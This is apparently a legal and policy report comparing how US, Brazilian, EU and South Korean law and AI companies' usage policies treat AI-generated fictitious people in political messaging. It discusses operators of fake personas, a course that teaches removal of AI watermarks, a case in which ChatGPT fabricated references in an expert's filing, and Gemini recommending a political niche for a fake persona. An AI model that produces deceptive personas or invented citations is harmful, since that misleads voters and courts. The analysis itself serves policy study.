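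One complaint in more than two years could mean either that campaigns comply or that viewers cannot tell which ads lack a label. An ad that Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, ran in June 2026 did include the notice, read out at the end by an AI-made version of the state's attorney general. The ad showed Nesbitt driving a tractor towards the fallen governor, Gretchen Whitmer.

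The larger gap is that Michigan's rule covers only paid ads, and the Wisconsin and California rules cover only messages from political committees. Jessica Foster, Emily Hart and the 304 pro-Trump accounts reached people through ordinary posts.

### California's law on hidden bots

California has a law that does cover ordinary posts, if software writes them. It took effect in July 2019, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* gives the main text. Someone breaks it only if all of the following are true:

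1. They use a bot to communicate with people in California online. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the definition, an automated account whose posts are wholly or almost wholly "not the result of a person".
2. They intend to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity.
3. They do this in order to deceive people knowingly about the content of the message.
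4. They want to encourage a purchase or "to influence a vote in an election".

A clear statement that the account is a bot removes the liability. The law exempts platforms.

Sam chose Emily Hart's pictures and captions himself, so she was not a bot. The invented nurse is not one either if her operator writes her lines and posts them by hand. Forty invented nurses whose posts and replies came from AI agents would probably be bots. Even then, an operator whose accusation about the hospital was true could argue that the content was true and only the speaker was false. A prosecutor could reply that the nurse's claim to have worked there for nineteen years is part of the content, and is false.

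The law has no enforcement provisions of its own. A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have let the attorney general and local prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). It would have covered any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human, whatever its purpose. The bot would have had to disclose at the start that it was a bot and answer truthfully if asked about this. The committee's amendments exempted accounts under human oversight. The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee shelved it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

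### AI voices on the telephone

In February 2024, weeks after the robocalls in President Biden's cloned voice, the Federal Communications Commission ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, as Cooley's *FCC* (2024) reports. The act prohibits calling a home with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has agreed beforehand or an exception applies, according to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024). It has a similar rule for mobile phones. The ruling covers AI that imitates "real or artificially created human voices", as JD Supra (2024) quotes it, so it includes voices that belong to no real person.

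People who receive an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully. Political callers have a limited exemption for home landlines but need consent to call mobile phones. Since the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* in 2025, trial judges in private suits no longer have to accept the commission's reading of the act.

Squire Patton Boggs (2024) stresses that the ruling does not ban AI voices. It gives people a say in who calls them, but someone who had agreed to a campaign's recorded calls could legally hear from the invented nurse, and federal law would not require the campaign to mention that she was not real. Some states do require disclosure. The Michigan Legislature's *2023 PA 0263* (2023) requires a recorded political message made mostly with AI to include a statement that AI was used. In California, a live person must introduce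 an automated call, ask whether the listener wants to hear the message, and say if the voice is artificial.

### Invented people who sell things

New York comes closest to requiring disclosure that a person does not exist, but its rule covers only commercial advertising. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a "synthetic performer" as a computer-made figure meant to look like a human performer who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer", so a copy of a real actress does not count. Anyone who advertises goods or services and knows that the ad contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose it. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

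The law took effect on 9 June 2026. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the country and says the state attorney general will probably enforce it, although the law does not name an enforcer. By the end of August, the firm knew of no major legal challenge but thought an advertiser might bring one on free-speech grounds. It also noted that a federal executive order of December 2025 sought to curtail state AI laws.

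One notice the firm suggests is "The performers shown in this ad are computer-generated and are not real people." A New Yorker who sees the invented nurse recommending cough syrup should therefore learn that she is not real. If the nurse attacks a candidate instead, the state's election law requires only a notice that the video "has been manipulated".

Emily Hart's captions were political, but the persona was also used to sell T-shirts, so a post promoting them might count as an advertisement with a synthetic performer under the New York law. It is unsettled whether that law applies to sellers outside the state, and a seller in India would be hard to fine.

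The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling a testimonial that falsely represents that the person giving it "exists". The rule, which the FTC attached to its *Warning Letter* (2025), took full effect in October 2024, and courts can impose up to $53,088 per violation. Croke Fairchild warns that an AI label does not make a testimonial from a fabricated customer lawful, though a notice that plainly called her fictional would at least weaken the claim that anyone had misrepresented her existence.

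The FTC has begun to enforce the rule. In December 2025 it sent ten warning letters and, on the same day, dropped an earlier order against an AI company over fake reviews, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). In April 2026 it charged TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. According to the FTC, the company had used bot-run profiles that posed as real users to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The final order set a $4 million judgment, of which TruHeight and its owners have to pay $750,000. A complaint in May against a supposed home repair business alleged that it had put pictures of real people beside fake reviews, as Inside Privacy (2026) reports. The rule applies whether the reviewer is invented or a real person's picture is used, because it protects the customer who reads the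 review.

This rule covers only testimonials about a product, service or business. A rival hospital would have broken it by paying for the invented nurse to praise its wards, but a campaign that uses her against a candidate does not break it. The FTC's ban on selling fake followers has a similar limit. Its definition includes accounts "not associated with a real individual", but the ban applies only where a buyer could use them to exaggerate the buyer's influence for a commercial purpose.

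### Foreign money and foreign agents

Two older federal laws depend on who is behind a message. The first bars foreign nationals, other than permanent residents, from spending money on any American election, federal, state or local. A wilful violation involving $25,000 or more in a year can bring five years in prison. A federal court upheld the ban in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), and the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. The lower court read the ban as allowing foreigners to spend money on arguments about issues. A foreign government that paid for the nurse to say "vote him out" would break the law. Ervin B. Hoskins's column on the costs of war with Iran, which did not need to mention a vote, looks more like an argument about an issue.

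The second law is the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. Anyone in the United States who does political or publicity work at the direction of a foreign government, party or company may have to register with the Justice Department. Registrants must also state on the material they distribute whom they work for. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987) the Supreme Court upheld the act's labelling rules, even though the act then classed such material as "political propaganda". A contractor in Ohio who ran forty invented nurses for a foreign ministry would have to register and label the posts, and voters would learn more from the ministry's name than from an AI notice.

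The act does little about operators abroad, such as the people behind Hoskins, or about unwitting helpers such as PeaceVoice. Prosecutions are also rare. In 2020, shortly before trial, the Justice Department dropped its case against Concord, the company it had accused of funding the Internet Research Agency. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct similar to traditional espionage.

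### Anonymous pamphlets and false medals

A state that wanted to extend New York's advertising rule to politics would have to deal with several Supreme Court decisions on anonymous and false speech.

In *Talley v. California* (1960) the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required handbills to carry the names and addresses of the people behind them. Manuel Talley had handed out leaflets calling for a boycott of shops whose suppliers would not offer equal employment. The Court reasoned that critics of the powerful have often needed anonymity, and that fear of reprisal can silence them.

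*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) extended this to elections. Margaret McIntyre had distributed leaflets against a school tax, and Ohio fined her $100 because some of them lacked her name. The Court struck down the law 7–2. It held that an author's name is part of a leaflet's content, so the author may leave it out. It also held that the name of a private citizen unknown to the reader adds little to an argument.

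Some of McIntyre's leaflets were signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which made one woman, helped by her son and a friend, sound like a group. This is a mild version of what the operator of forty invented nurses does, and the majority did not object to it. But the signature did not invent specific people with faces, careers and hospital wards, as the nurse personas do.

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a law that made this a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three, though the six gave different reasons. Four justices held that false statements do not lose First Amendment protection merely because they are false, and thought the public could correct this one, for instance with an online list of medal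 winners. The other two would have accepted a narrower law. Fraud remains punishable, and in 2013 Congress rewrote the offence to cover only people who lie about medals to obtain money or some other tangible benefit.

The invented nurse's claim to nineteen years on the ward is a lie of the same kind, and a state that made it a crime to invent her would probably lose in court. Courts have been much more willing to uphold disclosure rules. *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) let companies spend freely on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld a requirement that election ads name their sponsors. They accepted that such rules burden speech but noted that the rules do not prevent anyone from speaking. They reasoned that voters need the information to "give proper weight to different speakers and messages".

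### Rulings on the deepfake laws

Recent cases on deepfake laws have mostly gone against the states. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down California's AB 2655, which required social media platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-made election content. Bellamy explains in *Before the Truth Puts on Its Shoes* that federal law protects websites from liability for what other people post. States would therefore have to place any duty about invented people on whoever creates or posts them, and that person is often impossible to find.

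Mendez also struck down AB 2839. The plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody ad that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her. In a first ruling in October 2024, Mendez called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel", according to the Free Speech Center's *Political Deepfakes and Elections*. He wrote that the First Amendment protects even deliberate lies about the government, including those that cause real harm.

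Mendez was more favorable to disclosure rules in the same ruling. He accepted a requirement for spoken notices on audio deepfakes, but he rejected the on-screen label for parody because it had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. A short notice that leaves room for the message is more likely to survive a court challenge. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* reports that a court has also overturned Hawaii's law, again because it did not exempt satire.

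Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, also sued over Minnesota's law, which bans some deepfakes even with a label. One of the state's experts, a Stanford professor who studies online deception, submitted a statement containing academic references that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge excluded it. In January 2025 she still refused to block the law while the case went on, because Kohls's videos were obvious parody that the law did not cover and Franson had waited too long to sue. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. X, the social network, filed its own suit in April 2025.

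Minnesota's law appears to have survived so far. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*, whose list of statutes runs to March 2026, describes it as still under challenge, and at the end of June *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* listed only California's and Hawaii's laws as overturned by courts. A win for Minnesota would put a state that required only a notice in a strong position, but a loss may not show much about notice requirements, because Minnesota's law is a ban.

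### A duty to say that a speaker does not exist

The narrowest useful disclosure duty would apply when people try to influence an election by using a realistic invented person who claims first-hand experience. They would have to add a line such as "This nurse is a fictional character" but would not have to give their names. Satire would be exempt.

The case for this duty starts with *Citizens United*, because voters cannot give proper weight to a speaker if they don't know she is fictional. The duty also avoids the Court's objections in *McIntyre*. A stranger's name would not have helped anyone judge an argument about school taxes, but an account of events on a hospital ward is worth much less if the witness does not exist. Viewers can also learn that she is fictional without learning who made her.

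More speech, the remedy four justices preferred in *Alvarez*, works badly here. Anyone could check a claim to a medal against a list of winners. The hospital could say it had never employed a nurse by that name, but that would also be true if a real nurse were using a false name. Only the operator knows for certain whether the nurse exists, which is a good reason to put the duty on the operator.

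Opponents can answer that this notice is far more damaging than a sponsor's name. An ad can still persuade people after naming its sponsor, but a persona who admits she is fictional can no longer serve as a witness. The duty would in effect forbid a lie about the speaker's own life, which *Alvarez* protects. Courts usually apply a strict test to laws that compel speech, as the Supreme Court did in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), unless the laws concern plain facts in commercial advertising. That exception helps New York's law on synthetic performers but would not help a political version.

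None of the experiments on AI labels tested a label on invented testimony, so they give little support to either the state or the operator. If a notice had as little effect as those labels did, it would do little to weaken the operator's message, but the state might struggle to show why it needed one.

A state might try to avoid the problem by arguing that AI has no right to free speech. The AB 410 analysis quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who doubts that AI has such a right but adds that restricting its speech may violate people's rights. It also cites Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who think people may well have a claim if they carefully shape an AI's output to express their own views. The nurse's operator wrote every word she says. The state's argument might work against an autonomous swarm, but it is weakest against a small, hand-made persona like hers.

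The objection about anonymity is the hardest to answer. The duty would not apply to the real nurse who speaks through a generated face, because she exists. But if the candidate complained that she was invented, an official would have to find out who she was to clear her. In McIntyre's case, the complaint came from a school official who had supported the tax. Oakland Privacy, which opposed AB 410, similarly warned that whistleblowers depend on anonymity and may come to rely on bots.

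A rule that covers only AI would also miss the actress in scrubs who gives a false name. The FTC's older guidance on endorsements offers a commercial model. It says an advertiser who appears to show actual customers should either use real ones or disclose that the people shown, whether actors or avatars, are not customers. A similar political rule would depend on whether the witness was real, so courts could not fault the state for singling out a technology. The rule would have to exempt characters such as Harry and Louise, whom few viewers took for a real couple.

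The duty is easiest to defend for paid ads. Their sponsors generally have to identify themselves already, so an official could ask a sponsor whether the nurse in its ad exists without exposing anyone entitled to anonymity. For unpaid posts by private individuals, the arguments in *McIntyre* seem stronger than those in *Citizens United*, because checking whether the speaker exists would usually mean identifying the poster. A duty limited to paid ads would cover the television ads in the midterms, but not Jessica Foster or the redhead at the basketball court unless somebody had paid to promote their posts.

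## Legal definitions in Brazil, the European Union and South Korea

The First Amendment would probably stop an American state from banning the invented nurse's video. Brazil and South Korea both have bans that cover it, and in the last weeks before a vote, labeling the video does not make it legal under either ban. The European Union (EU) relies on disclosure instead, and its definition of a deep fake probably does not cover the video.

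### The Brazilian text

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the country's campaign rules and judges disputes about them. In 2024 it added a ban on deepfakes to its resolution on campaigning. The ban covers synthetic audio or video, used to harm or favour a candidacy, that is generated or manipulated to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, deceased or fictitious person ("criar, substituir ou alterar imagem ou voz de pessoa viva, falecida ou fictícia").

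Brazil's ban applies even with authorisation ("ainda que mediante autorização"), so it avoids the question, which arises under Minnesota's law, of who could consent for an invented person. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their registration or their seat.

The article just before the ban allows AI-made campaign material if whoever is responsible for it states prominently that it is synthetic and which technology they used. It also lets campaigns communicate with voters through avatars and chatbots, as long as these don't simulate a conversation with the candidate or another real person. Training slides from Mato Grosso's state electoral court (TRE-MT) describe an avatar as a fictional character, humanoid or not.

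One article allows labelled fictional characters, and the next bans fictitious people. A labelled mascot that answers questions in a chat window presumably falls under the first, and the same mascot asking for votes in a realistic video falls under the second. A campaign trying to comply would have to guess which article applies to cases between these two.

### The March 2026 revision

The court unanimously revised the rules on 2 March 2026 (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). The ban on deepfakes did not change, but TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) added several other rules, three of which affect invented people.

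The first is a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, during which nobody may post new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. The blackout covers only real people, so it does not restrict the invented nurse.

The second lets a judge shift the burden of proof to whoever is accused of posting a video if the complainant would find it excessively hard to show that the video is synthetic. The accused must then explain how and at what stages they used AI, and show that the information is true. This would help anyone who complained about the invented nurse.

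The third allows judges to remove whole profiles. It covers users who are provably false and those "vinculado a pessoa que sequer exista fora do universo digital" (linked to a person who does not even exist outside the digital world). The nurse seems to fit this description exactly, but a parenthesis after it refers to automated profiles and robots, and a person might run her profile by hand. The profile must also have been used repeatedly to commit electoral crimes or spread claims that the electoral courts have already found to be false. Forty invented nurses who correctly accused a candidate of closing a hospital would keep their profiles under this article, although platforms may delete fake or automated profiles themselves.

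### Dona Maria and the grandmother of the backlands

Dona Maria is an AI-generated character, an elderly Black woman who complains on social media about food prices and foreign tariffs and blames President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Daniel Cristiano dos Santos, a 37-year-old Uber driver from Rio de Janeiro state, invented her, according to *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* (Dias, 2026). He makes her videos with Google's AI tools for about $4 each. One video passed 8 million views and 20,000 comments, and most reactions suggested that people thought she was real.

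Elderly Black women overwhelmingly support Lula, so an invented one who is angry at him makes a useful critic. Fernanda Rodrigues of the research institute IRIS told Dias that the character creates an artificial sense of recognition and belonging among Lula's voters. Large pro-Lula pages responded with their own Dona Maria, who says she was wrong to believe in former president Jair Bolsonaro. By May, the most-liked video of this version had only about 2,000 likes.

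Santos denies any electoral purpose and, like Emily Hart's creator, seems to have found a way to make money. He has admitted to earning around $200 a month from Instagram, and he sells a $20 course that teaches people to make similar characters and remove the watermarks that identify the videos as AI-made.

In late April, three parties in Lula's coalition asked the TSE to suspend the character's profiles on Instagram, TikTok, Facebook and X. They alleged early campaigning, false information and a failure to disclose the use of AI clearly. The parties could complain even though the character resembled none of their candidates, whereas in New York only a candidate who appears in such a video has a private right to sue.

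Lawyers disagreed about whether she was a deepfake, even though the rule mentions fictitious people. Fernando Neisser, a law professor, thought it "evident" that she was illegal. Paulo Rená da Silva Santarém of IRIS was less sure, because the court had not yet explained whether any realistic AI creation qualifies or whether the maker must intend to mislead voters. The case was still pending before Justice Estela Aranha in mid-May.

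In July the electoral court of Alagoas, a north-eastern state, applied the rules to another invented woman, according to *Justiça Eleitoral barra personagem criada por IA* (Gullino, 2026). It ordered the removal of a post in which an AI-generated "vovó do sertão" (grandmother of the backlands) argued for voting for a politician known as JHC. She was an easier case than Dona Maria because she openly favoured a candidacy. A similar case was still before the TSE at the time.

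### The September ruling

The TSE settled part of the definition in a case about a real person, Jair Bolsonaro. Reuters' *Brazil’s Bolsonaro is barred from this year’s election* (2026) explains that he was under house arrest after his conviction for trying to overturn the 2022 election, and could not communicate publicly. In July his party's convention showed an AI-made version of him endorsing his son Flávio for president, according to AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026). Lula's party and its allies asked the court for an urgent order against the video.

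On 1 September the court refused by four votes to three. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) sets out the test that it adopted:

1. The content must be realistic enough to simulate a real recording.
2. Its purpose must be to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or expression of a person, whether living, dead or fictitious.
3. It must count as electoral campaigning. The judges approved this point by five votes to two.

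The court also decided, again by four votes to three, that streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement there into early campaigning.

Read literally, the ban had covered any animated character with a voice, but the realism requirement excludes most cartoons. The requirement does not clearly require that anyone was fooled. In a dispute over the 2024 mayoral race in Fortaleza, the TSE had treated the ban as objective, meaning that a complainant need not prove that the video could mislead voters. That position is compatible with the September test, which concerns how the video looks.

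The video of the invented nurse meets every condition of the ban on deepfakes. It looks like a real recording, it creates the image and voice of a fictitious person, and her operator posted it two weeks before the vote to make a candidate lose. Adding "This nurse is a fictional character" would probably not help, since the ban has no exception for labelled deepfakes. Her operator could argue that a video openly labelled as fictional no longer simulates a real recording, but a court that looks only at the pictures and sound would reject this.

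Dona Maria also looks real and is fictitious, so her case depends on whether she was campaigning. This is odd, because her viewers were just as wrong about her either way. TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000*, a ruling on early negative campaigning, confirmed an interim order to remove an unlabelled AI video that a federal deputy had posted. It suggests that attacking an opponent can be enough to count as campaigning. That case involved a politician, though, and Santos says he is not campaigning for anybody. A persona who sticks to grievances and never mentions the election has the best chance of staying legal, although she may be more persuasive than one who does.

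### Enforcement before the October vote

The September test mattered to more than 50 pending cases, according to *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). Some concerned videos that simulated endorsements and reports of polls that never took place. On 22 September the court ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to delete a deepfake that linked Lula's son to the diversion of pension money, according to *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (TARDE, 2026). On 21 October, four days before the run-off, the court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, suspended posts with artificial content after Lula's campaign complained about 32 profiles, according to *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (Agência Brasil, 2026).

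Invented supporters remained easy to find. In the same week, Toledo (2026) reported in *Perfis usam mulheres de IA em campanha por Flávio Bolsonaro e Lula* that BBC News Brasil had identified pages with almost 7 million followers on which AI-made women backed either Flávio Bolsonaro or Lula. Some of the pages sold adult content, as Jessica Foster's operator did. Panamerican Dispatch (2026) reported in *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* that videos with millions of views showed another invented woman dancing beside Flávio Bolsonaro at his rallies.

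The wording of the ban can't explain why these invented women were still online, at least where they openly campaigned. A court mostly acts on posts that somebody reports, and neither side had much interest in removing them all if both benefited from invented supporters. Anyone could also make another one in an afternoon for $4.

Platforms also removed posts that the rules may not have been meant to cover. Jornal de Brasília's *Meta diz que veto do TSE a imagem de IA derrubou posts* (2026) reports that on 4 October, the day of the first round, Meta said the TSE's veto on AI images had led to the removal of posts by ministers and activists. Meta advised users to check their files with a tool that reads Content Credentials. These records show that someone used an AI tool, but not that the picture misleads anyone. According to the Mato Grosso slides, the labelling rule exempts corrections of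 noise, focus and light, but not software that makes a candidate look younger or more attractive. A platform that sorts millions of files in three days is unlikely to make such distinctions well.

The newspaper O Estado de S. Paulo complained to the TSE later that month that Instagram had removed 31 of its posts about the elections, and asked for human review before any further blocks, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Meta remove posts de O Estado de S. Paulo do Instagram* (2026). Those removals may have been unrelated to the AI rules, but platforms share liability if they fail to remove unlabelled or prohibited AI content promptly, which gives them a reason to remove too much.

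### "Existing persons" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Article 50 requires people who use AI professionally to disclose that such content is artificial. The definition is broader than most American ones, since it would cover a faked flood or polling station. When the content depicts a person, though, the word "existing" seems to require that the person be real.

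The definition could be read to cover the nurse. She resembles existing persons in that she looks human, and the second half of the definition, about falsely appearing authentic, fits her. The duty is also meant to protect viewers from deception, and they are deceived. But on this reading every realistic human face would resemble existing persons, and the word "existing" would be redundant. The more natural reading is that the content must resemble somebody or something in particular. Commission guidelines can favour one reading, but they don't bind the courts, and the Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the word.

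The other items on the list produce some strange results. The operator probably has to label the nurse's video if she stands in front of a recognisable image of the hospital, because the video then resembles an existing place, but probably doesn't if she stands in front of a plain wall. She makes the same accusation in both versions, and viewers have the same reason to want to know that she is invented.

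Where a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, its maker must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A short credit at the end of a satirical film might be enough.

Article 50 also contains duties that do not depend on whether anyone exists:

- Companies that provide AI generators must mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The nurse's video should carry such a mark, but a viewer would not see it.
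- Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If the nurse answers voters' messages automatically, they should find out. If her operator types the answers, the duty doesn't apply.
- Publishers of AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper that accepted a column by Ervin B. Hoskins would normally meet that exception, so its readers would learn nothing.

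These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers had agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The marks help only if they stay in the content, and Santos was already teaching people to remove them. The Commission has also sponsored a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Its first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common icon with the letters "AI" or the local equivalent, but such an icon has the same weakness as Michigan's notice.

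The EU's regulation on political advertising is more useful against the invented nurse if somebody paid to promote her. Since 10 October 2025, political ads have had to carry a label identifying them as political and stating who sponsored them, which election they concern and whether the sponsor used targeting techniques. Viewers must also be able to find out who ultimately controls the sponsor. A rival party's name under the nurse's video would make many viewers doubt her story, though the sponsor would not have to disclose that she is invented. The regulation does not cover unpaid personal opinions, which presumably include Jessica Foster's ordinary posts. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU around the time the rules took effect, so an operator has fewer places to advertise and more reason to rely on ordinary posts.

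### South Korea's ninety days

Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act covers "실제와 구분하기 어려운 가상의 음향, 이미지 또는 영상" (virtual sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality) made with AI or similar technology. The text does not mention people. From 90 days before an election until election day, the article bans making, editing, distributing, screening or posting such material for election campaigning. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. Outside that period, campaigners may use the material if they clearly label it as virtual and AI-made.

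For the local elections of 3 June 2026, South Korea's ban started on 5 March. Using an invented nurse to attack a candidate for mayor in May would have broken it, even if she was labelled as AI-generated. A prosecutor would not have had to show that she resembled a real person. A still image of her would also have been illegal, whereas Brazil's ban covers only audio and video.

Candidates can't use realistic AI versions of themselves in that period either. Yoon Suk-yeol's campaign had used one, with his approval, to answer voters' questions before the 2022 presidential election, which he won. Brazil's rule also bans such versions in campaigning.

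South Korea's rule, like Brazil's, is limited to campaigning, so a persona like Emily Hart, who shared opinions about immigration to sell subscriptions, might stay legal there if she never supported or opposed a candidate. An operator could also build the nurse's following before the 90 days begin, but would then have to stop using her realistic face to campaign. The time window therefore restricts her more than it would in Arizona, where she is legal throughout.

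### What the broader definitions gain and what they catch by accident

The answers in the table are for material that campaigners post two weeks before the vote to influence the result. They are based on the wording of the rules, and the EU answers are for a picture in which nothing resembles a real place or event.

| Material | Brazil | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented nurse in a video, unlabelled | Banned | Probably allowed, with an invisible mark | Banned |
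| The same video with an AI notice | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Still photograph of the invented nurse | Allowed with a notice | Probably allowed, with an invisible mark | Banned |
| Real nurse speaking through a realistic generated face | Banned | Probably allowed, with an invisible mark | Banned |
| Obvious cartoon nurse made with AI | Allowed with a notice | Allowed, with an invisible mark | Allowed |
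| Candidate's realistic AI double, with consent | Banned | Allowed with a notice | Banned |

The main advantage of the Brazilian and South Korean definitions is that nobody has to decide whether the nurse looks like a particular woman, whereas in Minnesota an accidental resemblance could decide the case. The complainant has to show only that the video is synthetic and realistic and that somebody used it to campaign. Proving that a good fake is synthetic is still hard, so Brazil's rule on the burden of proof may matter as much as its definition.

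The Brazilian and Korean bans cover honest fiction as well as fraud. New Zealand's National Party used generic AI-made nurses who told no life story and misled voters about very little. Both bans would cover those ads if they were realistic videos, but neither would cover an actress who played a nurse and told an invented life story. The realism test protects cartoons but not realistic satire. A video of an AI-made mother earnestly thanking a politician for closing her children's school could be obvious satire to every viewer and still look exactly like a recording, and neither the Brazilian nor the Korean text expressly exempts it.

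The frightened nurse fares worst under these rules. Her account is true, but in both countries she would violate the rules by using a realistic generated face to campaign against the candidate who closed her hospital. Brazil's rule on proof could also force her to explain to a court how she made the video. In the United States she could cite *McIntyre*, but Brazil's constitution protects free expression while prohibiting anonymity, and the TSE's rules protect the online speech of a voter who is "identified or identifiable". She could still blur her face or appear as a drawing, since neither looks like a real recording of someone else. Either would protect her about as well as a generated face, and viewers would know that she was hiding her identity.

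Journalists are safer under the deepfake ban, because news reporting is not campaigning. The Venezuelan newsreaders that were identified on air as artificial could present the news in São Paulo without breaking the ban, if a court agreed that it was news. A government that wanted to silence them would have reason to call it propaganda. The safety of dissidents under a broad ban therefore depends on the court that decides what counts as campaigning, and Brazil's judges split four to three over the video of Bolsonaro.

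## How AI assistants should answer requests for a fictional spokesperson

Election laws and platform rules apply once a persona has an audience. Before that, its creator may ask an AI assistant for a name, a life story, a script or a portrait, and the company behind the assistant can decide what it will help with. The company has more freedom than a legislature, since it can refuse to write lines for the invented nurse even though an American state probably can't ban her.

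The company also has less evidence than a court. When the request arrives, nobody has watched the video yet, there is no label to inspect, and the user may not have said what the video is for.

### What the companies' rules cover

AI companies publish usage policies, which list what customers may not do with the product, and enforce them mainly by restricting or closing accounts. They also publish behaviour documents, which describe how the model should answer, and use them in training. A customer can therefore break the usage policy by posting a persona that the model wrote without objection.

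OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", and also political campaigning. Another clause protects real people from the use of their face or voice without consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity", but the invented nurse has no likeness to protect. The policies don't define impersonation, so it's unclear whether it includes posing as a person who doesn't exist. "Deceit" covers her, but the word is too broad to give a novelist or a dissident much guidance.

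OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* is more specific. Its prohibited uses include "fake endorsements, fake testimonials, fake voter letters, fake comments", and the nurse's story is a fake testimonial. However, the page defines campaigning as "scaled" messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so a single video might not count. Emily Hart's captions might not be campaigning at all.

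Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly covers invented people. Customers may not create "fake personas" to mislead audiences about where content comes from or "how widely a view is held", the second of which describes the forty nurses almost exactly. They also may not hide who is sponsoring a message meant to influence public opinion. The ban on misleading personas does not extend to "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction".

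A frightened nurse who speaks through a generated face is harder to classify, because her true story comes with an invented face and name. Anthropic's policy has no exception for pseudonyms, although it prohibits using Claude to unmask anonymous people in order to harass or intimidate them.

Anthropic's June 2024 policy banned promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) replaced this rule with rules against deception, because the ban had also hindered legitimate political writing. The 2024 policy also banned fake personas that misled people "without consent or legal right", a phrase that raises the same puzzle as the consent requirement in Minnesota's law. The current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, no longer contains the phrase.

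Anthropic describes how its AI should behave in a constitution published in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution*, which announced it, explains that the constitution replaces a list of standalone principles with reasons for acting in certain ways, and that ethics generally comes before helpfulness. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the constitution calls for equal depth and rigour across political viewpoints. An assistant that declines to invent a Trump-supporting soldier should therefore decline to invent a Democratic one on the same terms.

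The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's document on model behaviour, prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of "specific individuals or demographic groups". Neither users nor developers can override this rule. A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor breaks it, but a persuasive speech for a candidate, written for everyone, does not. Because the rule depends on a message's audience rather than its apparent speaker, it would allow a monologue by the invented nurse for voters in general but prohibit an honest leaflet that exploited the fears of young men in one town. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and none of the announced changes concerns political content.

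Google's rules come closest to a real-person requirement. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "Impersonating an individual (living or dead) without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". The nurse is neither living nor dead. Three other clauses might apply to her:

- Customers may not engage in "other deceptive actions", which is as broad as OpenAI's "deceit".
- They may not help with misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health. The nurse claims to have worked on a ward, though, and gives no medical advice.
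- They may not claim that a human alone created something AI generated. A video that passes as a phone recording arguably makes this claim without stating it.

Google allows exceptions for artistic, educational and documentary work. Its policy would probably have covered Emily Hart's unlabelled pictures, but it would be harder to apply to the conversation in which Gemini recommended her political niche.

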